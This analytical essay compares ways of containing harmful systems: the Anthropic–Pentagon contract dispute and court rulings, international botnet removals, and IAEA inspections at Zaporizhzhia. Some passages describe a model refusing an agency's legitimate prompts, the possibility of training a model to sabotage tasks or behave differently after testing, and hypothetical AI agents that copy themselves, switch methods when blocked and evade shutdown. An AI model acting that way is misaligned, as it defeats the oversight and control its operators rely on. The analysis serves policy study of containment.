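Anthropic's dispute was about contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans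 and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks in which the AI acts without human control.

In autumn 2025, the department demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused, and repeatedly offered to help the department change supplier.

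President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as writing that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found no basis for suspecting a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which the designation before her required.

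The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The court refused to suspend the designation in April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports, and upheld it two to one on 25 September. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts.

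The appeals court's majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the courts disagreed about what led to the ban: Lin found that Anthropic's speech had prompted it, while the appeals court attributed it to the contract dispute. The department can continue removing Claude from its systems, but other federal agencies may use it.

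Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of retaliation, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

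### What Anthropic could do to an installed model

The department's original case rested partly on a fear that Anthropic could control Claude remotely. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, wrote that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a declaration of 17 March, he called such interference reasonably likely.

The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted this. Anthropic's role in a deployment ends once it delivers the model to the department or one of the department's main contractors. The installed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what military users ask it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The ban on autonomous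 warfare was therefore only a contractual promise, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it or checking whether the department kept it.

This description came from Anthropic's head of public sector work, who had an obvious interest in it. But the department and its contractors run the systems and could have produced evidence of any hidden connection. They didn't, and the government changed its argument. By 24 March, Michael was writing only about the danger of updates, and the government's lawyers later said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

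The concern about updates is technically more reasonable. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than patch the old one, and it could in principle train the new model to refuse or sabotage certain tasks. The department and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it, and the government never explained in its record why those tests would miss a fault. The tests would not give complete protection, though, because a model may behave differently in use. Nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic planned to train a model to refuse or sabotage tasks in this way.

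In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. The incident shows how restrictions can take effect without sabotage. A developer can build in limits before delivery, but only against failures it has foreseen. If Claude Gov began to misbehave on a military network, Anthropic could warn the department and offer a replacement, but only the people running the machines could stop it.

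### When a cut-off can contain something

A supplier can cut off a military customer only if the customer's system still depends on the supplier. A Starlink terminal stops working when the signal stops, and a program on Azure stops when Microsoft closes the account. Claude Gov, however, needs nothing further from Anthropic once installed. Anthropic has more control over its commercial version, whose safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Having made a model gives a supplier little power over it after delivery, so the cloud companies that host a military model may have more power over it than its developer does, unless the army owns the machines.

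The supplier also has to know which customer to cut off. SpaceX could identify a terminal but needed Ukraine's list to tell which users were friendly. Microsoft could measure how much data was stored, but it relied on journalists to learn what the data was. In the hospital case, if the agent ran on a commercial cloud, hospital engineers could send the host the addresses of the attacking machines, and the host could match them to an account without reading any files. If the agent did its damage inside a military network, outsiders would have no such evidence.

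A cut-off achieves little if the customer can quickly get the same service elsewhere. Unit 8200 reportedly considered Amazon as a replacement. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. The Russian army had no equally good replacement available, which is probably why the Starlink restriction had such a sudden effect. Replacements matter less in a malfunction, because an army that has lost control of an agent has no reason to restart it with another host. They do matter if the army wants the agent to keep running, or if the agent can copy itself.

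Finally, the supplier must be able to withstand retaliation from the customer. Russia had little commercial leverage over SpaceX, but the American government had a great deal over Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred worried business customers contacted it. Anthropic could afford to fight, and its valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion during the dispute, but a smaller supplier might have given in.

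The September ruling may make this exposure worse. The National Law Review warns that, on the majority's reading, a software provider could be a supply chain risk merely because it can cut off a customer for not paying, and an application developer could be one because it can send updates. If later courts agree, the American government could legally exclude a supplier for being able to stop a military system from outside, and companies that wanted to keep their defence contracts would have a reason to give up that ability. Henderson's dissent would leave more room for suppliers that state their restrictions openly.

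### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes an open-weight model gives up nearly all of its power to restrict or cut off a customer. Z.ai could not have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack, and it could not stop an army from running an agent on the same model.

The army could run its copy without the developer, which would not see the prompts or results and might not know that the army had the model. If the developer removed the model from public download sites, existing copies would still work and their owners could make more. Even if the developer somehow disabled one model, the army could download another. Restrictions trained into the model offer little help, because a user with the weights can retrain the model to weaken those restrictions.

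A developer of open-weight models would also have no protection from retaliation. It might forbid military use in its licence and threaten to sue, but a government could punish it for that while its army kept using the model. Anthropic risked its contracts over restrictions it could not enforce technically. An open-weight developer would run a similar risk and know even less about what its customer was doing.

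Other suppliers may still have some influence. If the army rents its computers, the cloud host can close the account, and if the agent communicates through a commercial satellite network, the operator can disconnect it. Neither company could do this to an army with its own data centre and communications. Outsiders would then have to protect the targets, persuade the army to act or, at much greater risk, sabotage its computers.

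### A company's right to decide

A company that cuts off an army may affect who lives and dies, although no voter or court has given it that responsibility. Michael complained that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. Amodei replied that the restrictions concerned broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. But the objection does not depend on who was right about Anthropic. In 2022, one businessman made the decision about Sevastopol. If a cloud host closed a military account that also supported ambulance dispatch, patients could suffer because of a contract they were not party to and a decision they had no say in.

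None of these companies was neutral either. SpaceX helped Ukraine against Russia, and Microsoft enforced its own policy after public criticism. Lack of neutrality is less of an obstacle to a cut-off than to an inspection, because a supplier can cut off a customer that doesn't trust it enough to grant it access. However, each cut-off makes the next one less likely to work, because armies that have seen a supplier use its power will look for domestic suppliers or buy their own machines.

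The best argument for letting a company act anyway is that it can act quickly. Thousands of Starlink terminals lost service almost at once, while the court cases about Anthropic have lasted months and a treaty would take years. An AI agent breaking into hospitals' computer systems could finish its attack before any public body met.

The cases only partly support this argument, because the companies acted quickly once they had decided to, but took a long time to decide. Microsoft took 50 days to act after the article. Russian units had long relied on Starlink before SpaceX introduced the list. OpenAI let its benchmark run continue after the alert of 27 June. A company is likely to act in time only if somebody brings it clear evidence and it has already decided what evidence is enough.

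A narrow emergency power for suppliers is easier to justify than a general right to judge a customer's conduct. A contract could let the supplier suspend a service for a day or two when it has evidence that an AI system is causing serious harm outside the customer's network. The supplier would have to tell the customer at once, keep records and leave any longer suspension to a court or regulator. The customer would have consented in advance, which answers much of the objection that a supplier has no authority to intervene. In the United States, Congress would probably have to state that such a clause does not make the supplier a supply chain risk. Armies might accept the clause for research and office systems, but they would have good reason to refuse it for anything soldiers depend on in combat.

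## Removing malicious software from computers in other countries

A cloud company can stop a customer's program by closing the customer's account. A botnet, however, runs on computers that belong to thousands of unrelated people in many countries. Most of the owners don't know that someone has infected their machines with malicious software. Each machine regularly contacts a command server and carries out the orders it finds there, such as sending spam, stealing files or installing ransomware.

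Defenders can contain a botnet in three ways because so many machines depend on so few servers. Police can seize the servers under the law of the country that hosts them. Defenders can also redirect the machines' traffic to their own server, called a sinkhole, which sends no commands and records every machine that connects. Seizure and redirection cut off the operators, but the malicious software stays on the infected computers, and anyone who regains the address it contacts can use it again. Defenders can therefore use a captured server to send a command that makes the software delete itself. This changes a stranger's computer, often without asking the government of the country where it is located.

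Police, companies and volunteers used these methods against four botnets between 2008 and 2025. None of the botnets used AI.

### Conficker and the domain registries

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It appeared in November 2008 and infected several million Windows computers. Each day it used the date to compute a new list of domain names and tried to contact them, so police had no fixed command server to seize. Because the operators could send orders by registering any one of those names, defenders had to block the whole list.

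The Conficker worm contained the formula for generating the domain names that its operators could use to control it. Researchers worked out the formula, calculated the names in advance and registered them first. They pointed the names to sinkholes, which are servers that record connections from infected computers. Internet providers used these records to find infected customers, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009). The volunteers came from security companies, universities and domain registries and called themselves the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the domain name system, assigned two staff members to help them. The operators still registered some names before the group did, and researchers at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company, helped the group to prevent this.

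On 4 March 2009, researchers discovered a variant of Conficker that was much harder to block. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .fr), according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). SecurityWeek counts 103 country-code domains among the 110. ICANN staff had less than four weeks to contact every registry responsible. The country-code registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, and local law sometimes made it difficult to block names.

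ICANN could not give these registries orders, so the group relied on their agreement. China's national registry had joined the effort in February, alongside American companies. A registry that agreed only had to reserve a list of mostly meaningless names that few customers would want, and no foreigner needed access to a computer in its country. These limited demands probably did as much as goodwill to bring rival states into the same operation.

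The Conficker Working Group (2010) says its biggest success was keeping the worm's author from taking control of the botnet, and credits ICANN and the national registries. But the group had blocked only the route that relied on domain names, and the March variant also let infected machines pass files directly to one another. In April the operators installed a further variant on some of these machines. That variant removed itself on 3 May but left the direct network in place, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*.

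The Conficker Working Group never identified who wrote the worm. It considers its inability to clean the infected computers its worst failure, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reports that millions of machines still carried the worm in January 2011. However, the worm's operators never launched the massive attack that many people had expected.

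### Retadup, cleaned from France

Retadup was another worm, which criminals used mainly to mine the cryptocurrency Monero on other people's computers. The Czech security company Avast found a design flaw that let whoever controlled the command server make the worm delete itself. Most of the servers were in France, so Avast approached the cybercrime centre of the French Gendarmerie at the end of March 2019. The police obtained a copy of a server's disk from the hosting provider and gave Avast parts of it that contained no personal data, according to Dark Reading's *AV Vendor, French Gendarmerie Take Down a Transnational Worm*.

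Tom's Hardware's *Avast Commandeers Cryptomining Botnet With 850,000 Systems* reports that the police then needed a prosecutor's permission, which came in July. On 2 July they replaced the criminals' server with one Avast had prepared. Several thousand machines contacted it in the first second. By 19 August the server had cleaned more than 850,000 machines, according to TechSpot's *Avast and French police stop cryptomining worm, disinfect 850,000 computers*. The FBI dealt with the infrastructure in the United States. Nobody had made any arrests.

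Few of these computers were in France. SecurityWeek lists Peru, Venezuela, Bolivia, Mexico and Ecuador as the most affected countries. The French prosecutor had authority over a server in France but not over computers in these countries, and the accounts by Avast and the press mention no request to any Latin American government. In Venezuela, it would have been hard to know which government to ask, because France had recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in February, but Nicolás Maduro's government still ran the country.

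Avast stressed that its method did not make the victims' machines run any extra code. The new server sent a reply that caused the worm to remove itself. InCyber's *A release of digital hostages*, which puts the botnet at more than 1,260,000 machines, reports that several legal and technical experts still asked which country's law applied. No affected government is known to have protested.

Retadup does not appear to have returned, but the operation did not fix the weaknesses that had let it in. Most of the cleaned machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft stopped supporting the following January, so other criminals could infect them again.

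### Emotet and the delayed removal file

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and later became a service for delivering other criminals' software, including TrickBot and the Ryuk ransomware. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* reports that American investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that Emotet had infected between April 2020 and January 2021. Authorities took control of its servers in January 2021. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight countries that took part in the operation: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. Ukrainian police arrested two people.

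The police then used Emotet's update system to send infected machines a new file from the captured servers. The file made the machines report to servers run by the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, and instructed them to uninstall Emotet on 25 April. The three-month delay probably gave owners time to look for other malicious software that Emotet had installed. SecurityWeek estimates that the removal reached about a million computers.

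Europol had coordinated the January seizure, but it told SearchSecurity that the BKA led the removal and that Europol was not involved (*Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*). The BKA treated the removal as part of its criminal proceedings. The US Justice Department emphasised where the action had taken place, saying that foreign agencies working with the FBI had replaced the malware "on servers in their jurisdiction" (quoted in Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies*, 2021). American officials could therefore say that the FBI had not altered anybody's computer. More than 45,000 of the infected machines were in the United States, which had at least agreed to the operation by taking part. The other participants could likewise agree on behalf of computers on their own territory, but not elsewhere.

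Emotet came back in November 2021, less than seven months after the removal. Researchers saw machines infected with TrickBot downloading a new version of Emotet. TrickBot was one of the programs that Emotet had spread, and the removal file had deleted only Emotet. Police had taken the servers, but people who knew how to rebuild the botnet were still free.

### PlugX and the offer to each country

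PlugX is a remote-control program that hackers linked to the Chinese state have used since at least 2008. A version that appeared around 2020 copies itself onto USB sticks, so it can reach computers with no internet connection, as the Stuxnet worm did in Iran. Every copy of one variant contacted the same internet address, which the operators later abandoned. In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia obtained the address for $7.

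Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that their server received about 1,000 requests a second. In six months they recorded 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 active on a typical day. The 2.5 million figure overstates the number of infected computers because many internet providers regularly give a computer a new address. The malware's encryption was weak. Half of the key was in the program and the other half came from the server. The program did not check whose server it was, so anyone else who had bought the server's address could have taken over the infected computers.

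Aimé and Meslay found two ways to remove the malware. In the first, a single reply from the server would make it delete itself from the computer, but an infected USB stick would stay infected. In the second, a longer exchange would install a small program that also cleaned any stick plugged in at the time. The researchers considered this very intrusive because the program would have to rearrange the owner's folders and delete files the malware had collected. The campaign mostly used the first method.

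Sekoia could have sent that command to every infected machine that contacted its server. Its researchers worried about the legality of a mass clean-up, according to The Record's *PlugX malware infections more than 170 countries*, and proposed "sovereign disinfection" instead, in which each country's police or national emergency team would get the data on its own infections and decide whether to remove them. In a week, Sekoia built a website where officials could log in and select networks or ranges of addresses. Its server sent the removal command only to machines in the selected networks and ranges.

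The Paris prosecutor's office opened the operation to remove PlugX malware on 18 July 2024, with Europol's help. Thirty-four countries asked for the records, 22 showed interest in removing the malware and ten did so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The server sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses, a number equal to about 6 per cent of the addresses seen on a typical day.

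Sekoia was not surprised by the low number. In an update quoted in The Hacker News' *PlugX Malware* (2024), it said that the countries requesting removal were not the most infected ones and that some had selected only a few networks. Nigeria, India, China, Iran and Indonesia had the most infections, according to SoS-VO's *Researchers Sinkhole PlugX Malware Server With 2.5 Million Unique IPs*. China's position was especially awkward because, to clean its machines this way, its police would have had to accept French help against a program that American investigators say the Chinese government paid for. It is unclear why 12 of the interested countries did not go ahead, although Sekoia's update suggests that each needed a legal framework first.

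In the United States, the FBI relied on a rule of criminal procedure that lets one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more federal districts. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* explains that when an infected machine contacted the French-held server, the server requested its address and sent the deletion command only if the machine was in the United States. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect other files or copy any content. The agency told owners afterwards, through their internet providers, because early publicity might have led the hackers to change the malware.

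Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI obtained nine warrants and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. In December 2024, the FBI still believed that many infected machines remained. It could not reach offline computers or unplugged USB sticks. The hackers kept using other versions of PlugX, and Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists reports of new campaigns in 2025 and 2026.

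### Whether removal needs the other state's permission

In the three removal operations, officials had clear legal authority over the servers. Their authority over the infected computers varied much more.

| Operation | Permission where the defenders acted | Permission from states with infected computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Agreement of each domain registry | Not needed, because defenders changed no infected computer |
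| Retadup | French prosecutor, with FBI action in the United States | None reported from Latin America |
| Emotet | Authorities in the participating countries | Implied for participants, none reported from others |
| PlugX | Paris prosecutor's office | Ten countries through Sekoia's website, and a federal court for American machines |

The case for acting without permission starts with how a botnet works. An infected computer in Peru contacted a server in France, and French police, who lawfully controlled the server, changed its response without breaking into the computer. The owner lost only a program that was stealing electricity and computing power, and would almost certainly have agreed if anyone had been able to ask. Police would also have had to approach dozens of governments, and any official they contacted could have leaked the plan to the criminals.

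The opposing argument is that the deletion happened in Peru, regardless of where the police were. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Governments disagree on how this applies to computers. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no specific ban on cyber operations that merely infringe another state's sovereignty. In September 2019, about two weeks after Avast announced the Retadup operation, the French defence ministry took the much stricter view that a foreign state breaches French sovereignty if it produces effects on French territory by digital means. Peru could have argued on the same grounds that France breached its sovereignty by deleting the software from computers there.

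Existing agreements offer little help with removing malicious software from computers abroad. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets police in one country obtain data stored in another if a person with lawful authority over the data consents, but this provision does not cover deleting it. France's highest criminal court ruled in June 2025 that investigators may capture data from a device abroad, with extra procedural requirements when the device is in another EU state, according to the Gendarmerie nationale's *Décision de la Cour de cassation relative aux conditions de captation*. The ruling protects a French prosecution but does not settle whether the other country may object.

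A plea of necessity would also be hard to establish. Once defenders control the server, the operators can no longer send commands through it, so deleting the software is seldom the only way to prevent harm. Aimé and Meslay reply that a dead botnet can be revived if someone else acquires the address, as they had shown for $7. This is a good reason to remove the software eventually, but the danger is in the future, and there is usually time to ask for permission.

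There are two practical reasons to ask a country's government before deleting malware from computers there. A command that works in tests can still damage an unusual machine, such as a hospital scanner with old software, and a foreign police force would not be there to repair it. Deletion can also destroy evidence that the government could use to learn what spies took from its ministries.

The most serious objection is about precedent. If French police may delete a program in Peru because a French prosecutor considers it malicious, Chinese police could claim the same right over a program that helps dissidents get around censorship. Sekoia's approach avoids this problem by removing PlugX only in countries that request it, but it leaves many machines infected. Its ten countries cleaned a few thousand machines, while the French police removed Retadup from more than 850,000 without reported permission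 from the countries most affected. Part of the difference is that the two worms spread differently and Retadup was larger. But most of the PlugX infections were in countries that did not request removal, and no technical improvement would have changed that. Leaving those machines infected is acceptable when the botnet is already in a sinkhole, but it would be much harder to accept if the malware were about to destroy their owners' files.

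### Emergency response teams and the FIRST suspension

Sekoia's offer depended on someone in each country being ready to accept it. In many countries this is the national computer emergency response team (CERT), which helps organisations under attack and exchanges warnings with teams abroad. Their engineers often cooperate even when their governments do not, because an infected computer in one country can attack computers in another.

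The United Nations has tried to protect emergency response teams. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, and should not use their own teams for malicious international activity. The two duties depend on each other, since a government has little reason to spare a team that is helping to attack it. The General Assembly called on states to follow the norms, but they are voluntary and do not require anyone to share information with another country's team.

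The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is the main international association of these teams, with about 600 members in 2022. It keeps a directory of trusted contacts and runs channels for exchanging technical details. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. The main reason appears to have been Western sanctions and export controls, since FIRST is legally based in the United States. It had also suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules.

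There was also reason to doubt the neutrality of some Russian teams. Russia's national centre for computer incidents belongs to the FSB, the domestic security service, so a warning about a weakness in Ukrainian networks could have reached people who wanted to exploit it. But Britain's national team is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, and Russia could raise the same objection. A blanket suspension also treats state and private teams alike.

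Kaspersky, which had helped block Conficker's domain names 13 years earlier, was among the members affected. Kaspersky (2022) said that the decision hurt the whole international community of experts and called "the fundamental principle of trust" into question. The company had an obvious interest in keeping its membership, and there is no public case of an attack spreading further because of the suspension. The damage would be hard to see anyway, because it consists mostly of warnings that nobody sends. Teams could still contact one another directly, but an engineer in Warsaw who found an infected Russian server would have had to find the right person in Moscow, and perhaps ask a lawyer before writing.

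ICANN made a different choice that month when it refused a request from Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister, to revoke Russia's top-level domains. It said that its job was to keep the internet working and that it did not take sides. ICANN is also an American corporation, but running a directory of names raises fewer export problems than sharing details of security flaws. Its refusal preserved the kind of cooperation that had worked against Conficker. If a similar worm appeared now, ICANN could still ask the Russian registry to block the domain names the worm would use, but Russian engineers might no longer be in the group that calculated those names.

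### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Suppose the AI agent attacking the hospitals works through thousands of hijacked computers in thirty countries. The botnet operations would be a good guide if its copies depend on a shared service. If every copy sends its requests to one commercial AI model, the model plays the role of the command server, and the company hosting it can stop all the copies by refusing their requests. Agents may also coordinate through a shared service. OpenAI's agents left messages in a package store, and many of Tencent's collected their results in public inboxes. Whoever runs such a service can close it, or keep it open for a while to learn which machines are connecting to it, as with a sinkhole.

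The comparison also holds for credentials. If many agents use the same stolen password or access key, its owner can shut them all out by cancelling it, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. But an agent that has already used the password to create another account will keep its access until somebody finds that account.

AI agents are less predictable than the Conficker worm. Conficker's code was fixed, so defenders could calculate weeks ahead which domain names it would contact. An agent can choose a new method after the old one stops working, as Tencent's agents did when Amap blocked their requests. Defenders who block one method therefore can't assume they know which one the agent will try next.

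AI agents would also be harder to remove. PlugX contained a deletion command, which the FBI could test on its own machines before using it. An agent may have no such command, and a message telling it to stop could affect different copies differently. In a later operation against a botnet of more than 200,000 devices, hackers working for a Beijing company tried and failed to stop the FBI, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*. Those human hackers had to notice the operation and decide how to respond, which agents could do within seconds at any hour.

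Many agents also use lawful cloud services, which are harder to block than Conficker's domain names. Almost nobody else needed those names, so the registries could block them with little disruption to other people. If an agent stores its files with a large cloud host, blocking that host's address would cut off thousands of ordinary businesses. Only the host can single out the agent's account, which raises the same problems of evidence and jurisdiction that Microsoft faced with Unit 8200.

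The most important difference is that an AI agent with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep working without a command server. A machine infected with Retadup could do little harm once it lost its server, because people had to send it new orders. Capable models need far more memory and faster chips than most household computers have, so defenders might have to search hundreds of data centres, each of which could hold a complete agent, instead of millions of homes.

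Country-by-country consent would work less well against self-copying agents than it did against PlugX. A country that removed PlugX from its machines benefited whatever its neighbours did, apart from occasional reinfection by USB stick. With self-copying agents, 29 countries could remove every copy from their machines and then be reinfected from a thirtieth that had refused. A website like Sekoia's could still be useful, even to an unrecognised authority, because officials need only know which networks are theirs and have the organisers' trust.

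## International inspectors at the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Sekoia could remove PlugX remotely, but inspectors have to visit a nuclear plant to check it. To reach the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, they have to get past both the Ukrainian and Russian armies. The plant has six reactors and is the largest nuclear plant in Europe. Russian troops captured it on 4 March 2022 and still hold it. The front line in this area follows the Dnipro River, which runs past the plant.

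The UN General Assembly regards the plant's territory as Ukrainian. In October 2022 Russia claimed to have annexed the region, and President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to take over the plant. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, now controls it. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the IAEA, which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

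The reactors have produced no electricity since September 2022, but the fuel in them and the spent fuel in storage still give off heat. The pumps that cool the fuel run on power from outside lines or, if those fail, from diesel generators. If both failed for long enough, the fuel could overheat and release radioactive material.

### How the inspectors got in

The agency needed Ukraine's permission for other states to consider the visit lawful, and it needed Russia's because Russian forces controlled access to the plant. Both armies also had to hold their fire along the road there.

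In June 2022 Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that had run the plant, at first opposed a visit by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, because it thought his presence would legitimise the occupation. Ukraine accepted a mission that summer as shelling hit the site, but the route was still in dispute. Russia had wanted the inspectors to travel through Russia, which would have implied that the Russian border was the proper way into the plant. In August, according to the French government, Putin told the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that the inspectors could come through Ukrainian-held territory.

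Grossi's team drove from Kyiv and crossed the front line on 1 September 2022, after shelling delayed it for several hours. He left inspectors behind, and the agency has had staff at the plant ever since. Each team has up to five members, who stay for about five weeks, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA's report highlights Russia's military presence at Zaporizhzhia NPP*.

Every change of team required new travel arrangements. In December 2024 a drone hit one of the agency's vehicles on the road to the front line. In March 2025 a new team reached the plant through Russia for the first time, and Ukraine protested that Russia had forced this route on the agency. Russia had given up the route in 2022 but obtained it now because the other road was dangerous.

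### Working with the occupier

The agency already had a legal right to inspect nuclear material at the plant. Ukraine's safeguards agreement, in force since 1998, lets inspectors verify where the material is, and a 2006 protocol gives them wider access. On the day Russian troops took the plant, Ukraine told the agency that it had lost control of the material there. The agency has continued to inspect it under Ukraine's agreement. Treating the plant as Russian would have weakened the agency's right to inspect, because Russia is a nuclear-weapon state and its own agreement lets it choose which civilian plants to open to inspectors.

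The inspectors' safety work at Zaporizhzhia depends on Ukraine's invitation and Russia's tolerance, because the safeguards agreement does not cover safety. No treaty obliges a state to let foreign inspectors check its diesel generators or cooling water.

The inspectors at the plant deal every day with Russian-appointed managers. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), a report by Grossi to the agency's board, shows how the agency tries to keep these dealings from implying that it recognises Russia's claim to the plant. In the second paragraph, the agency says it complies with the General Assembly resolution rejecting the annexation. The third paragraph records the board's refusal to recognise Russia's claim. A footnote refers back to the second paragraph when the report later mentions Russia acting as the plant's owner, including in a licensing inspection by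 the Russian regulator, supplies from Russia and Russian approval of an emergency plan.

The inspectors also pass information between institutions that have stopped communicating. The plant no longer sends its radiation readings automatically to Ukraine's nuclear regulator. Instead, it gives them to the resident team several times a week, and the agency publishes them.

Grossi can deal with Rosatom partly because the agency's member states have stated the legal position separately. In 2023 the General Conference, in which all members vote, called on Russia to withdraw its troops and return the plant to Ukrainian control. In 2024 it added that Russia should give the inspectors "unrestricted and timely access" until the plant was returned. This wording places a duty on Russia because it controls the plant, without accepting that it has a right to do so. The conference demanded withdrawal again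 in September 2025, by 62 votes to 7 with 46 abstentions, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine (2025).

Russia has objected to such resolutions but has not expelled the mission. World Nuclear News' *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised by Russia* reports its objection to one the board passed in March 2024. A month after the September 2025 vote, Russia accepted the agency's plan for a local ceasefire. The board passed another resolution on 5 March 2026, the same day technicians finished repairs under a later ceasefire. Russia evidently distinguishes between the governments that vote against it and the agency staff it deals with. It is harder to tell whether the resolutions have reduced the inspectors' access, because the plant's managers have usually cited security or given no explanation when refusing it.

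Political support among the members has also weakened. The March 2026 resolution on attacks against Ukraine's power grid was milder than earlier ones. It passed by 20 votes to 4 with 10 abstentions, and the United States opposed it, according to AFP's *US opposes UN nuclear watchdog resolution on Ukraine power grid strikes* (2026). The American delegation said it still supported the agency's work in Ukraine but considered the resolution unnecessary, as Babel's *The US, Russia vote against IAEA resolution condemning attacks* (2026) reports.

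### The pillars, the principles and their limits

Grossi set out his "seven pillars" of nuclear safety in wartime on 2 March 2022, two days before Russian forces captured the plant. Operators must preserve the physical integrity of their facilities and keep all safety and security systems working. Staff must be able to do their jobs without undue pressure. A plant also needs secure outside power, a supply of spare parts, radiation monitoring with emergency plans, and reliable communication with its regulator. These are ordinary requirements from the agency's existing standards. In the summer of 2025, the agency judged that the war had wholly or partly compromised six of the seven at Zaporizhzhia.

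The five principles apply only to this plant. Grossi presented them to the UN Security Council on 30 May 2023, after repeated talks with the leaders of both countries, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *IAEA Director General presents plan for protection of Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2023). Under the principles, nobody should attack the plant or launch an attack from it. Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons or to base troops who could attack from it. Nobody should put the plant's outside power supply at risk. Essential equipment should be protected from attack and sabotage, and nobody should do anything that undermines the principles.

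Grossi called the principles "the bare minimum" (World Nuclear News' *Grossi says Zaporizhzhia principles 'step in right direction'*). They require much less of Russia than the General Conference's resolutions, which call for all unauthorised troops to leave. The second principle excludes only troops who could be used for an attack from the plant. Russia can therefore say that it observes the principles while its National Guard stays in the buildings. Ukraine can support them without conceding that the guards have any right to be there.

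The agency enforces the principles only through publicity. The resident team reports on whether the parties observe them, and the director general announces any violations (Nuclear Engineering International, *IAEA chief unveils vital guidelines to prevent nuclear accident at Zaporizhia NPP*). In July 2024 the General Assembly called on both sides to implement the principles, but it cannot compel them to do so either.

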